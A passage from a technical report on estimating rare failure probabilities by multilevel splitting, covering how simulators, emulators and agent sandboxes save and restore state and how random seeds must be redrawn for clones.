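A controller's memory is also missing unless the tester puts it in the user data block. The integration state includes that block, so restoring the state also restores any accumulated error the controller stored there.

Sleeping objects are a more recent exception. Since December 2025, MuJoCo has had an option, off by default, to stop simulating objects that have come to rest. Fully saving such a scene requires copying the whole mjData, because the integration state lacks some precomputed values for sleeping objects. An ordinary restore wakes these objects. This matters little for a box on the floor, but an object that started the episode asleep in mid-air, where it would otherwise stay until something touched it, would fall after an ordinary restore.

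A restore can also change what the agent observes. MuJoCo computes its sensor readings before it updates the positions, so after each step the readings describe the moment before the update. MagBotSim advises users to recompute all derived quantities after a restore. This updates the readings, so an agent that uses them gets its first observation one time step earlier than in the unbroken run. A shift of one two-millisecond step will rarely change a failure probability, but it will make an exact comparison of the two runs fail. Saving the observation the agent was about to receive solves the problem.

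### Why a missing warm start matters less than it seems

MuJoCo finds the contact forces by minimising a cost function that has exactly one minimum. Its solver starts from a guess, called the warm start, and improves it until the result is within a set tolerance. If the solver converges, the warm start affects only the last few digits of the answer. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), since version 3.11 two of the engine's solvers check whether the warm start is already within the tolerance and, if it is, use it as the result without iterating.

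A snapshot without the warm start therefore leads to a slightly wrong next state, and contacts amplify such errors exponentially. If an error of 10⁻¹² metres doubled every tenth of a second, it would reach a centimetre after 3.3 seconds. By then a clone might trip over a kerb that the original run had stepped across. According to MuJoCo's documentation, all rigid-body simulators have this sensitivity, and so do real objects. MuJoCo also guarantees exact repetition only within one version and on one type of processor, so moving snapshots between different machines can also make runs diverge.

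This rules out exact reproduction, and therefore the strict test of whether a snapshot is complete, but it usually has almost no effect on the estimate. Splitting needs the right probability of failure after each snapshot, and it doesn't matter which clones fail. If 100 of 1,000 clones would reach the next level with the warm start, about 100 will reach it without the warm start, though they may be different clones.

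A short calculation supports this. Suppose that random disturbances soon spread the clones of a snapshot over a normal distribution of positions with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and that the missing warm start shifts this distribution by 10⁻¹² metres. For such a small shift, the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.4 times the shift divided by the standard deviation, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both sets of clones then follow the same rules, which can't increase this distance. The chance of failure therefore changes by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, however chaotic the later motion is. For a snapshot with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, this is a relative change of at most 0.04%.

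The argument depends on random disturbances affecting the same quantities as the missing warm start before the error grows. If nothing random happens after the restore, each snapshot leads to a single outcome, and a tiny error can change that outcome. The average over many snapshots may still be nearly right, but the calculation no longer guarantees it.

It also depends on the solver converging. Users sometimes limit the number of iterations to save time, particularly in MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors and similar chips. The starting point then significantly affects the result. Worse, the error from leaving out the warm start could push every clone in the same direction at every restore, for instance by making the first contact forces too weak. The warm start of the humanoid above takes only 280 bytes, so there is little reason not to save it.

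### Genesis World's two ways of saving

Genesis World, another physics engine for robotics, offers a light state object and a full checkpoint. Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* lists the light object's contents for each type of material. For rigid bodies, the object holds joint positions, velocities and accelerations, the positions and orientations of the parts, and a friction ratio. The checkpoint adds the control inputs, the contacts, the solution for the contact forces and the warm-start data. A scene restored from a checkpoint matches the original's continuation bit for bit.

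The light object has changed over time. An earlier description, Genesis World's *Checkpoints*, lists the same rigid-body fields except the accelerations and the friction ratio. A tester who varied friction between episodes and relied on that list would have lost this hidden parameter at every restore.

The light object has no compatibility check, so restoring it into a scene with different objects either fails or corrupts the state without warning. The checkpoint includes a fingerprint of the scene, and Genesis World will not load it into a different one.

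Genesis World can simulate thousands of copies of a scene in parallel. The light object is convenient for splitting because it can restore some copies while the others carry on, whereas the checkpoint covers the whole batch.

Restoring the light object also makes it the scene's new initial state. If the tester later tries to start a new episode by calling the reset function without naming a state, the run starts from the restored snapshot. With a level-1 snapshot from the hidden-fault example, episodes that should fail 1% of the time would fail 20% of the time if the snapshot had the fault and 0.2% if it did not.

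Restoring even the full checkpoint restarts the sensors, which then have no record of the run that led to the snapshot. This makes no difference for a sensor that reports the current position, but a sensor with a delay would lose the readings it had not yet delivered, so the tester has to save those separately.

### When the clock goes back to zero

The checkpoint restores the simulated time, but restoring the light object sets that time to zero, whichever snapshot the object came from. If the tester uses the simulator's clock to enforce the time limit, this has the same effect as a step counter that resets on every restore.

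Consider a robot that carries a load for 10 seconds. Its grip slips in three stages, and it drops the load at the third slip. At any moment, the rate of slipping is 0.02 per second, regardless of how long the robot has already held on. The number of slips in 10 seconds then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.2, and the true failure probability is the chance of at least three slips,

p = 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2) = 0.00115.

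If each slip is a level and every restore sets the clock to zero, the robot has 10 seconds for each slip instead of 10 seconds for all three. Each stage then succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−0.2) = 0.181, and the estimate is 0.181³ = 0.0060, about five times too high. The error grows quickly with the number of stages.

| Stages before failure | True probability | Estimate with the clock reset | Ratio |
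|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
| 6 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 470 |

In this model, when slips are rare, the ratio approaches K! for K stages. This is because all K slips must fit into one period with a correct clock, while each slip has its own period with the reset.

Storing the elapsed time with each snapshot and adding it to the simulator's clock corrects the time limit, but not anything else that depends on the clock. For example, if a script makes a pedestrian step into the road at 8 seconds, a clone restored at 7 seconds with its clock at zero will meet the pedestrian 7 seconds late, which can make the estimate too low. The full checkpoint avoids both the time-limit error and the delayed events.

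A related problem in MuJoCo is that its physics state excludes the time, so a clone restored from it takes on the clock of whichever run last used the same memory. Version 3.8.1, released on 11 May 2026, made one of the solvers process the constraints in a pseudo-random order, with the simulated time as the seed. The clock then affected the contact forces, and two runs in the same physical state but with different clocks could differ in their last digits. Version 3.9.0 replaced the time with a fixed seed about two weeks later, according to MuJoCo.

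MuJoCo also resets a run automatically if a position, velocity or acceleration becomes invalid or too large. It returns the scene to its default configuration, sets the time to zero and raises a warning. Violent collisions can cause such values, and splitting concentrates simulations on runs that are heading towards violent collisions. A program that ignores the warning will continue the run as though the robot were suddenly safe again, with its full time limit remaining. Testers should decide in advance whether to count such a run as a failure, and check for the warning after every step.

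### Two kinds of saved state in the Arcade Learning Environment

A game emulator imitates a console's hardware in software. Its state consists mainly of the console's memory and processor registers, which are easy to copy. Researchers have long used the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) to train and test game-playing agents. It runs games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console with 128 bytes of working memory.

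Most of the randomness in ALE comes from an option called sticky actions. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, at every frame the emulator repeats the previously executed action instead of the agent's choice with probability 0.25. The designers chose this value because it was the highest at which human players noticed no delay. Sticky actions add the random generator and the previously executed action to the full state. The previous action is easy to forget because the screen doesn't show it.

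ALE can save its state with or without the state of its random number generator. Shimmy's *Atari Environments* documents a Python interface that leaves the generator out by default, and warns that restoring such a state won't give an identical environment. This default is useful for splitting because a restore doesn't reset the generator, so if the tester restores the same snapshot repeatedly in one emulator, each clone receives different random numbers. The JuliaHub manual for a Julia version of the interface also notes that repeated restores won't lead to the same outcomes.

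A snapshot that includes the random number generator's state is the right choice for checking completeness. If the tester used it for splitting without reseeding, all clones would get the same sticky actions. The planning library plangym lets users choose whether to include this state through a setting called clone_seeds.

Neither kind of snapshot covers the software around the emulator. Shimmy's interface can repeat each action for a random number of frames. It draws that number from a separate generator in the Python code, so a tester who uses this option must save that generator as well as the emulator's to repeat a run exactly. If sticky actions and random frame counts are both off, the emulator has no random input, and clones will differ only if the agent acts at random.

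### When the programming style prevents copying

MuJoCo and ALE can save their state because they store it as data. SimPy, a Python library for simulating queues, factories and networks, stores part of its state in paused functions. The user writes each process, such as a machine or a customer, as a Python generator, a function that can pause partway and continue later. A machine's process might start a job, pause for five minutes of simulated time, then wait for a delivery. While it is paused, Python stores the line it had reached and the values of its local variables. The simulation's state consists of this information for every process and the queue of future events.

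Python has no way to copy a paused generator or write it to a file. *Efficient Tree Search in SimPy* (henrikw, 2025), a post on the SimPy mailing list, describes a project that searched through possible decisions in a simulated industrial process. Without this ability, the project had to rerun the simulation from the beginning to reach each new branching point, so it spent more time repeating earlier steps as the search went further.

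In reply, Andrei Savu suggested copying the whole program instead. On Linux, the fork command creates a second process with the same memory as the first, including the paused generators. The operating system copies a block of memory only when one of the processes changes it, so a fork uses little time or extra memory at first. For splitting, each run could pause when it crosses a level and wait until the tester has drawn the snapshots. It would then fork once for each clone and give it a new seed, since the fork also copies the state of the random number generators.

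This works, but the snapshot is now a paused process instead of a file. It takes up memory until its last clone has started, it can't move to another machine, and it is lost if the computer restarts. The clones also need a way to report their results. A fork copies only the thread that calls it, and it doesn't copy other processes. The simulation on the mailing list handed heavy calculations to another thread or process, so it would have to fork when none of those calculations was running.

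The alternative is to rewrite each process so that its progress is stored as ordinary data. Instead of pausing a function at its third line, the program would keep a record with the entry "waiting for delivery" and the relevant numbers, and a separate function would decide what happens next. Copying the records and the event queue would then copy the simulation. For a large existing model, this rewrite may be more work than implementing splitting.

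### Simulators written as pure functions

Some simulators take this approach to its conclusion. They consist of a pure function, meaning one whose output depends only on its arguments and which changes nothing else:

new state = step(state, action, random key).

The random key acts as the seed for that step. The function leaves the old state intact, so a program can save a snapshot by keeping that state and restore it by passing it to the function again. It can clone the state by copying it or by using the same data a second time.

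This style also makes it hard to accidentally omit part of the simulator's state. In an ordinary program, a step may read a counter or a buffer that the programmer forgot to save. A pure function can't read anything outside its arguments, so whatever affects the next step must be in the state, the action, the key or the fixed parameters of the scene. The agent's memory must be explicit too, which is easy if the agent is a neural network that takes its memory as an input and returns the updated version.

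MJX works in this way, and it suits the large batches that splitting uses. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a robot-training framework built on MJX, runs the whole loop of agent and environment on the graphics processor and trains some controllers in minutes on a single chip. For splitting with 1,000 runs, the program can hold all the states in one array, with a row for each run. When a run first crosses the level, the program copies its row to a separate array of snapshots. To clone the snapshots, it draws 1,000 row numbers at random and copies the corresponding rows in one operation. The states can stay on the chip throughout, although the chip may introduce small variations between repeated runs.

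Some simulators keep the random number generator in the state too. In TorchSim, which simulates atoms and molecules, the generator is part of the state object and advances at every step. Setting the global seed of the underlying software has no effect on it. Copying the state therefore copies the generator, and two clones will follow the same path unless the tester gives each a new seed.

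## Saving and restoring agents that work in software environments

An agent that works with a shell, a browser and a database has state in at least four places. The language model's context, the text it receives before each reply, holds the instructions, the earlier commands and their results. Process memory holds the data of running programs, such as the variables of an open Python session or the contents of a browser tab. The disk holds files, installed packages and cookies. Outside services hold state too, such as the rows of a remote database or a website's record that the agent has logged in.

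An agent's context is easy to copy because it is text. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that early text-based agents could return to a previous step with almost no overhead by cutting off the end of the conversation. But this doesn't restore a file that a coding agent has deleted.

### What each kind of copy contains

Testers can copy the environment at several levels. A process is one running program. A container is a group of processes that share the host's operating system but have their own view of the files and network. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware.

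| Method | What it copies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | The memory of one process and the thread that called the fork | Other threads, other processes, files |
| Process checkpoint with CRIU, a Linux tool | A whole tree of processes, with threads, memory and references to open files | The contents of the files |
| Docker commit | The container's changed files | All running processes |
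| Virtual-machine memory snapshot | Everything in the machine's memory, including its operating system | The disk, unless the tester saves it at the same moment |

None of these methods copies anything outside the machine, and the agent itself can be outside it. According to Dong and colleagues, the coding frameworks SWE-agent and OpenHands run the agent's control program on the host and use Git to reset the files in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. Git doesn't restore processes, so if the agent has started a web server, a reset restores the old files but the server keeps running the newer code it has in memory.

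### Copying only what changes

DeltaBox saves files and process memory together. It keeps the files in a stack of layers, and only the top layer is writable. To save a state, it freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it, so later changes go into the new layer. To restore, it switches back to the old stack, which takes 0.19 milliseconds.

DeltaBox saves process memory by forking the agent's process and freezing the copy as a template. To restore the process, it forks the template. DeltaBox also writes the changed memory to disk with CRIU in the background, so it can rebuild the process in about 9 milliseconds if it has discarded the template. If other threads or child processes are still running, DeltaBox restores the whole process tree from the CRIU files instead.

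This is fast because little changes between steps. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed 12% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. They compared several ways of saving both files and processes during a tree search, in which an agent tries several solutions and often returns to earlier points.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and rerun its commands | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
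| CRIU plus a copy of the files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for the language model, so saving doesn't delay the agent. In the tree search, saving and restoring took over 40% of the total time with either virtual-machine system, but 1–2% with DeltaBox.

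Splitting with fixed levels has less need for fast saving and restoring than tree search does. The earlier example with six levels and 1,000 runs per stage involves about 500 snapshots and 5,000 restores, which would take about 44 minutes of machine time at E2B's speeds. At ten minutes each, the 6,000 trials would take 1,000 hours, so faster snapshots would reduce the total time by less than 0.1%. Speed matters more for adaptive splitting because the branching point is unknown until the run ends. If the tester saved a snapshot after each of 50 turns, E2B would add almost a minute to every ten-minute run.

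Some tools are too complex for DeltaBox's fast method, such as Innovus, a commercial chip-design program that keeps gigabytes of data in memory and runs many threads. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forks an entire running container, including its threads, files and internal network connections. It runs the container on gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel. Because gVisor keeps all the records that a kernel normally keeps, the system can copy them without administrator rights or changes to the host. The forked containers share memory until one of them changes it.

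The usual way to clone an Innovus session is to save the design to disk and load it into a new process. For one design this took 86.5 seconds, while TimeTravelContainer took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. With TimeTravelContainer, six sessions of the smaller design used 7.5 gigabytes of memory right after the fork and 12.2 gigabytes once each had made its own changes. With the usual method, they used 25 to 28 gigabytes.

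The system that Guo and colleagues built can move the unshared memory of snapshots to disk while they wait for their stage to finish. A copy can resume at once and load its memory as needed. The system can also fork a session onto another computer, which would let a tester spread the clones of a stage over a cluster.

### Saving only the disk

If no program is running when a snapshot is taken, there is no process memory to save. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this in *SPROUT* to simplify snapshots of coding agents. In each turn, the model writes a message with one or more commands, the sandbox runs them, and the results go into the context. Each command must finish before the next one starts, and the agent may not leave processes running in the background, so by the end of a turn, everything in the sandbox that will matter later is on the disk.

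SPROUT therefore saves the disk and the agent's context after each turn, storing only the disk blocks that changed. To restore a state, it starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk and gives the agent the matching context. Linux systems often keep temporary files in memory, and a restart would erase them, so a tester who copies this design should check that no folder keeps its files there.

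Forbidding background processes also changes the environment under test. If the deployed agent can start servers or long-running jobs, the restricted test can't measure failures that involve them, such as a forgotten script that keeps deleting files. The estimate may then be wrong for the deployed agent, even though it is unbiased for the restricted one.

### What splitting needs beyond a fast restore

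All three systems are used for search or training, and none of these papers estimates a failure probability. A search system may pick the most promising state and steer the agent from there, but splitting must choose among the snapshots at random and let the agent continue as it normally would.

SPROUT shows how much steering can affect an agent's results. When an attempt fails, the model reviews it using the test results, chooses a point to return to, and writes the first turn of the new attempt. With GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks, this raised the share of tasks solved at least once to 85.8%, using less than half the tokens of four independent attempts. When the agent resumed without the prepared turn, the share was 49.6%. A splitting estimate that used such prepared turns would measure the agent with this guidance rather than the agent alone.

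Clones must also be isolated from one another. DeltaBox can run many branches inside one virtual machine, where they share the operating system and all files outside the task's repository. If one clone writes a password to a shared folder, the next clone could read it even though nothing in its own history put it there. This could make the estimate too high. The tester can prevent this by giving each clone its own virtual machine or by extending the layered file system to every folder the agent can write to.

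Computing the score can change the state as well. Running a test suite leaves caches and temporary files, which the agent may later notice. DeltaBox takes a snapshot before such tests and restores it afterwards, keeping only the result. A tester can compute the score for splitting in the same way.

### Saving between turns

For these agents, saving all parts of a snapshot at the same moment means saving them between turns. Suppose the model sends three commands in one turn: back up a table, delete it, and load it again from the backup. If a tester saved the disk after the second command, the table would be missing. Paired with the context from before the turn, that disk would give the restored agent a missing table and no record of deleting it. Paired with the context from after the turn, it would give the agent a record of having already restored the table. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore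 allow branching only between turns. A tester could also save mid-turn by including the commands still waiting to run, but every clone would then begin by running those same commands.

If a run crosses a level in the middle of a turn, the tester can note the crossing and save the snapshot when the turn ends. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the tester records the highest score reached during the turn. If the run has crossed two levels by then, each of its clones counts as an immediate success at the next stage. To detect failures, the tester has to monitor each command, because a check at the end of the turn would miss a table that was deleted and then restored.

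The saved context should be the text the model would actually receive. In long episodes, the agent's software may shorten the conversation or replace older parts with a summary. If the tester saves the full log and has a model summarise it again on restore, the new summary may leave out a warning that the old one included.

DeltaBox needs extra care because it saves while a request to the language model is in progress. A separate process handles the request and holds the reply until the agent is ready. If the tester gave that reply to every clone, they would all repeat the original run's next turn, so each clone must send its own request.

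### State outside the sandbox

Restoring a snapshot of the sandbox can't undo a change to a remote database or take back an email. These effects ruin the estimate, and they are dangerous if the services are real, because splitting concentrates on runs that are close to causing harm.

Suppose the failure is deleting a table on a remote server, and 100 of 1,000 clones would do so if each had its own server. If they share one server, only the first of these clones can delete the table. A test that counts successful deletions would then record one failure instead of 100, while a test that only checks whether the table is missing would count every later clone as a failure.

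Restoring a snapshot also doesn't reset clocks outside the sandbox. If a virtual machine resumes two hours after its snapshot, its programs either see the clock jump forward by two hours or run two hours behind the rest of the world. A login token that had 30 minutes left at the snapshot may have expired. Suppose that at every restore 30% of the clones can't continue because their token has expired. With six levels there are five restores, so the estimate is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the true value.

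Systems designed for safe operation may prevent an exact restore. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that controls what an agent may do with files, tools and remote services. If someone withdraws a permission after a checkpoint, returning to the checkpoint doesn't restore the permission. This is sensible in deployment, but in splitting it would give a clone fewer permissions than the original run had at the checkpoint. The software also doesn't automatically resend a remote request whose outcome is unknown after a crash, because the service may already have acted on it.

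Dong and colleagues list several remedies for remote changes: transactions that the service can cancel, messages held back until the agent has chosen a branch, and actions that compensate for earlier ones. These remedies suit a search that eventually puts one branch into effect. Splitting doesn't need any branch to take effect, so the tester can replace the remote services with simulated ones inside the sandbox. A local database, mail server and login service then become part of the snapshot, and each clone gets its own copies. The simulated services should read the time from a clock that the snapshot also restores.

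A simulated service must reproduce the real one's normal behaviour and its faults, including delays, lost messages and partial failures. If it never fails, the test can't detect harm that begins with a service failure.

### How recorded responses change the estimate

When a service is too complex to simulate, a tester may record its responses in one episode and reuse them in others. This is harmless for responses from before the branching point, because they are part of the clone's history, but reusing one recording for what happens afterwards is a problem.

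Consider an agent that pays invoices through an online service. In 2% of episodes the payment goes through but the confirmation doesn't arrive, and the agent then pays again with probability 0.05. When the confirmation arrives, the agent pays twice with probability 0.00001. The true probability of a double payment is

p = 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.00101.

| Response used in the test | Estimate of p |
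|---|---|
| New response drawn in each episode | 0.00101 |
| Recorded confirmation every time | 0.00001 |
| Recorded missing confirmation every time | 0.05 |

The estimate is 100 times too low with the recorded confirmation and 50 times too high with the recorded fault. Each estimate is for the probability of failure given one particular response, rather than the overall probability, so adding clones won't correct the error.

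Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice explicitly in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*. Their system, BOA, searches the tree of an agent's possible actions and adds up the probability of the paths that end safely. It calculates each path's probability from the model's words alone and treats the environment's responses as fixed by the agent's tool calls. This is correct for a sandbox that always responds the same way. For the payment service, the result would depend on which response the sandbox gave. BOA also leaves out paths whose probability is below a chosen limit, although many unlikely paths could together account for most of the probability of a rare failure.

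Drawing each response at random from a large collection of recordings avoids relying on a single recording, but it can lose the correlation between responses. Suppose a service is down for the whole episode in 2% of episodes, and the agent causes harm if three requests in a row fail. The true probability of harm is 0.02, but drawing the three responses separately gives 0.02³, or 0.000008, which is 2,500 times too low. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a general example of this error for milestone tests. If one hidden variable decides whether every step succeeds, and it is favourable with probability r, then testing two steps separately gives an estimated success rate of r², while the true rate is r. For the payment service, the tester should draw one complete outage pattern per episode and save it in the snapshot.

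Recorded responses also have to match the agent's requests. If a clone deletes a customer and then looks the customer up, it should get an error, but a recording from the parent run may still return the customer's details. Requiring an exact match avoids such contradictions but may leave few usable recordings. When Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for earlier checkpoints that their agents could reuse, comparing the full history of messages and commands found a match for only 2 of 248 runs. Differences in timestamps, process numbers and temporary folder names were enough to prevent a match. Comparing the files instead found a match for 91.

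### Has anyone applied splitting to these agents?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied multilevel splitting to a language-model agent that uses tools. The closest work is a 2024 comparison of milestone tests by Højmark and colleagues. They drew starting points from the agent's own successful runs of the previous milestone, which is essentially splitting with fixed levels. When they counted a complete run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for just one of ten tasks. But these tasks were easy enough to check with 100 complete runs each, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for rare failures.

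More recent studies of rare failures in language models mostly avoid the problem of restoring an environment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* estimates how often transformers with one to four layers produce a particular next word, by applying adaptive splitting to their internal activations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies importance sampling to a model's possible replies to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses importance sampling, and for most harmful requests its estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with plain Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000.

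Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting rare-event methods such as weighted ensemble sampling to agents, but the 2026 study described earlier used that method only for text generation.

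## Random seeds and fresh randomness after a branch

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which keeps a block of numbers as its state. At each request, a fixed formula turns the state into one random-looking number and updates the state. The seed sets the first state and so determines everything that follows. A stream is the sequence of numbers that one starting state produces. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* compares the sequence of states to a circular path, because the state eventually repeats. The period is the number of draws in one lap. According to *Parallel Random Numbers* (Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, 2011), the popular Mersenne Twister has a period of about 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ and a state of 2.5 kilobytes. That is almost as large as the integration state of the simulated humanoid described earlier.

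If the full state x included the random number generator's state, x would determine the rest of the run, and the chance of failure h(x) would be 0 or 1 for every snapshot. Splitting therefore has to treat the generator's future outputs as random inputs that aren't part of x, and give each clone new ones. If a snapshot stores the generator's state, a restore for splitting should replace that state with a different one for each clone.

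### What to keep and what to draw again

An episode usually has several sources of randomness, and at the branching point each has a past and a future.

| Source | Keep from the snapshot | Draw anew for each clone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Floor friction, motor strength, starting positions | Nothing |
| Sensors | Readings on their way, any drift so far | Noise in later readings |
| Other actors | Decisions already made, such as to cross the road | Later decisions |
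| Agent's policy | Past actions, any random choice made for the whole episode | Later actions |
| Sticky actions | The action last executed | Whether the emulator repeats it at each later frame |
| Language model | The text so far | Later tokens (words or parts of words) |

Some simulators draw random numbers long before they use them. A flight simulator might fill a table with the wind gusts for all 1,000 steps when the episode starts. The snapshot then contains the future gusts, and a new seed doesn't change them. Under the earlier rule for hidden variables, the tester can redraw these gusts from their distribution given everything that has happened so far. If the gusts are independent and the unused ones have not yet affected anything, this is their original distribution. If each gust depends on the one before, the new series must continue from the last gust used. If the agent has already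 received a forecast computed from the table, the new gusts must be drawn given that forecast, so it is simpler to keep the table.

Other simulators use randomness only at the start. According to the Farama Foundation, the only randomness in Gymnasium's MuJoCo environments is Gaussian noise added to the initial state. Clones in these simulators can diverge only if the agent acts at random.

### Clones that repeat their parent

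If restoring a snapshot also restores the state of the random number generator, all clones of that snapshot receive the same random numbers and follow the same path. With fixed levels the estimate stays unbiased, because each clone taken alone still continues with random numbers that its path had not used before the snapshot. But the clones add no information, because the seeds of the first M episodes already determine what happens in later stages. The variance therefore can't be lower than that of plain Monte Carlo with M episodes.

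In the earlier example, with p = 10⁻⁶, six levels and 1,000 runs per stage, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 original seeds leads to a failure, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise it is about 0.001 on average, a thousand times too high. The average over many experiments is right, but no single experiment comes near the true value. The error is visible in the success counts, because once all the runs of a stage descend from one episode, either all 1,000 cross the next level or none do.

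With fixed levels, one clone of each snapshot can safely keep the parent's generator, because the parent stopped at the crossing and its next random numbers are still unused. In adaptive splitting, no clone can do this. The parent has already run to its end, and the tester kept it because its later path went high enough.

If a clone in adaptive splitting keeps its parent's random number generator state, it repeats the parent's path and reaches the same maximum. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is unbiased when each replacement is a new draw from the distribution of runs above the level. New draws sometimes exceed every earlier maximum, which is how the level eventually reaches the failure threshold. With repeated paths, the level can only climb through the maxima of the original n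 runs until all the remaining runs share the highest one. The algorithm then discards all of these tied runs, and the estimate is zero unless one of the original runs failed. A program that ignores ties and always drops exactly k runs would never finish.

Old scripts for the Arcade Learning Environment can cause this error. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* explain that the older function for saving the full system state is equivalent to calling the newer one with the random generator included.

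### One seed for every restore

A restore may instead set the generator to a fixed seed, for example by rerunning setup code that calls seed(0). Every clone of every snapshot then gets the same noise.

For example, a drone might cross each of six levels only if a strong gust hits it just after the stage begins, which has probability 0.1, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶. The first stage uses 1,000 independent episodes, and about 100 of them cross. The results depend on how the tester handles the five restores that follow.

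| Random numbers after a restore | Estimate in one experiment | Average over many experiments |
|---|---|---|
| New for every clone | Usually within about 25% of 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| New for every stage, but shared by all its clones | 0.1 with probability 10⁻⁵, otherwise 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| One seed, chosen at random for the experiment and reused at every restore | 0.1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.01 |

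If the clones within a stage share random numbers, the estimate is still correct on average but very imprecise. Reusing the numbers from stage to stage also makes the average wrong, here by a factor of 10,000, because the gust that carried a run over one level recurs and carries it over the next. This breaks the requirement that a continuation be independent of the past. Using a million clones per stage wouldn't change the last two rows, because the clones all get the same gust.

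In practice, noise rarely determines the whole outcome, so the error is usually smaller than this, but a fixed seed can still be very unrepresentative. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* gives the example of a short program that simulates a random walk, moving up or down by 1 at each step. With the seed 439, all ten steps go up, a valid outcome with probability 1 in 1,024. If the score were the height of the walk and every restore set the seed to 439, each clone would start with ten steps towards failure.

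Runs restored from different snapshots could still become alike if they all use the same sequence of random numbers. This has been seen in molecular simulations, which often keep the temperature steady by giving the atoms random kicks. Uberuaga, Anghel and Voter (2004), in *Synchronization of trajectories in canonical molecular-dynamics simulations*, observed that initially independent runs became synchronized when they received the same sequence of kicks. Georgescu, Denny and colleagues (2012), in *Locally disrupted synchronization in Langevin molecular dynamics*, describe such runs as converging, under certain conditions, to a single master trajectory.

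The mistake has also occurred in popular molecular-dynamics packages. Cerutti and colleagues found a fault in them, which Salmon and colleagues trace to a failure to save and restore the random number generator's state properly.

### How much correlated clones are worth

Clones can share only some of their randomness, so that they are neither identical nor independent. For example, a simulator may have one random number generator for the wind and another for the robot's grip, and the tester may reseed only one of them.

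Let R clones continue from the same snapshot. Write Y_i = 1 if clone i crosses the next level and Y_i = 0 if it doesn't. Each Y_i has variance v, and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the clones' success fraction is

Var = (1/R²) × [R v + R(R − 1) ρ v] = v × [1 + (R − 1)ρ] / R.

With n independent clones the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of clones,

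n_eff = R / (1 + (R − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 10 clones | 100 clones | 1,000 clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of clones never exceeds 1/ρ, however many the tester adds. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, limits a snapshot to the equivalent of 100 independent clones.

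With the two generators, suppose a gust comes with probability 0.2 and the robot then loses its grip with probability 0.5. A clone crosses the level if both happen, which has probability 0.1, so v = 0.09. If all clones share the gust but not the grip, two clones both cross with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 and the correlation is 0.04/0.09 ≈ 0.44, so ten of these clones estimate the crossing probability exactly as precisely as two independent ones.

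Overlapping streams are another source of correlation. If clones start at random points in the same repeating sequence, one may reuse another's numbers. Salmon and colleagues point out that this is a version of the birthday problem, which asks how likely two people in a group are to share a birthday. The expected number of overlapping pairs among n streams of L numbers each is about n²L divided by the period. With 6,000 clones that each use 1,000 numbers, a generator with period 2³² would produce about eight overlapping pairs. With a period of 2⁶⁴, the chance of even one is about 2 in a billion.

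Eight pairs among 6,000 clones would barely affect an estimate. Systematic overlap is much worse, and it usually comes from the seeds. If a program seeds its generator from the clock in whole seconds, all clones that start in the same second are identical, however long the generator's period is.

Clones also resemble each other because they share a history, which no choice of seeds can change. In the hidden-fault example, clones of a run with the fault are far more likely to fail than clones of a run without it. Over all snapshots, this alone gives the outcomes of two clones of the same snapshot a correlation of 0.10, so ten clones are about as informative as five runs from separate snapshots. If clones tend to succeed or fail together, the random numbers are therefore not necessarily the cause. To separate the two causes, the tester can restore one snapshot many times, run the clones in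 batches of ten, and compare the spread of the batches' success fractions with the spread expected from independent runs. These clones all have the same history, so any excess spread comes from the random numbers.

Both kinds of correlation affect the error bars. *Efficiently Answering Durability Prediction Queries* (2021) accounts for them in fixed splitting, where every crossing produces r copies. It counts the final successes (here, agent failures) descended from each starting episode and computes the variance of these counts, which works because different episodes' families are independent. Suppose 1,000 starting episodes, with ten copies at each of five levels, produce 100 failures, all descended from four episodes, 25 from each. The estimate is 100/(1,000 × 10⁵) = 10⁻⁶. Its relative error would be 10% if the failures were independent, but is 50% when calculated from the family counts.

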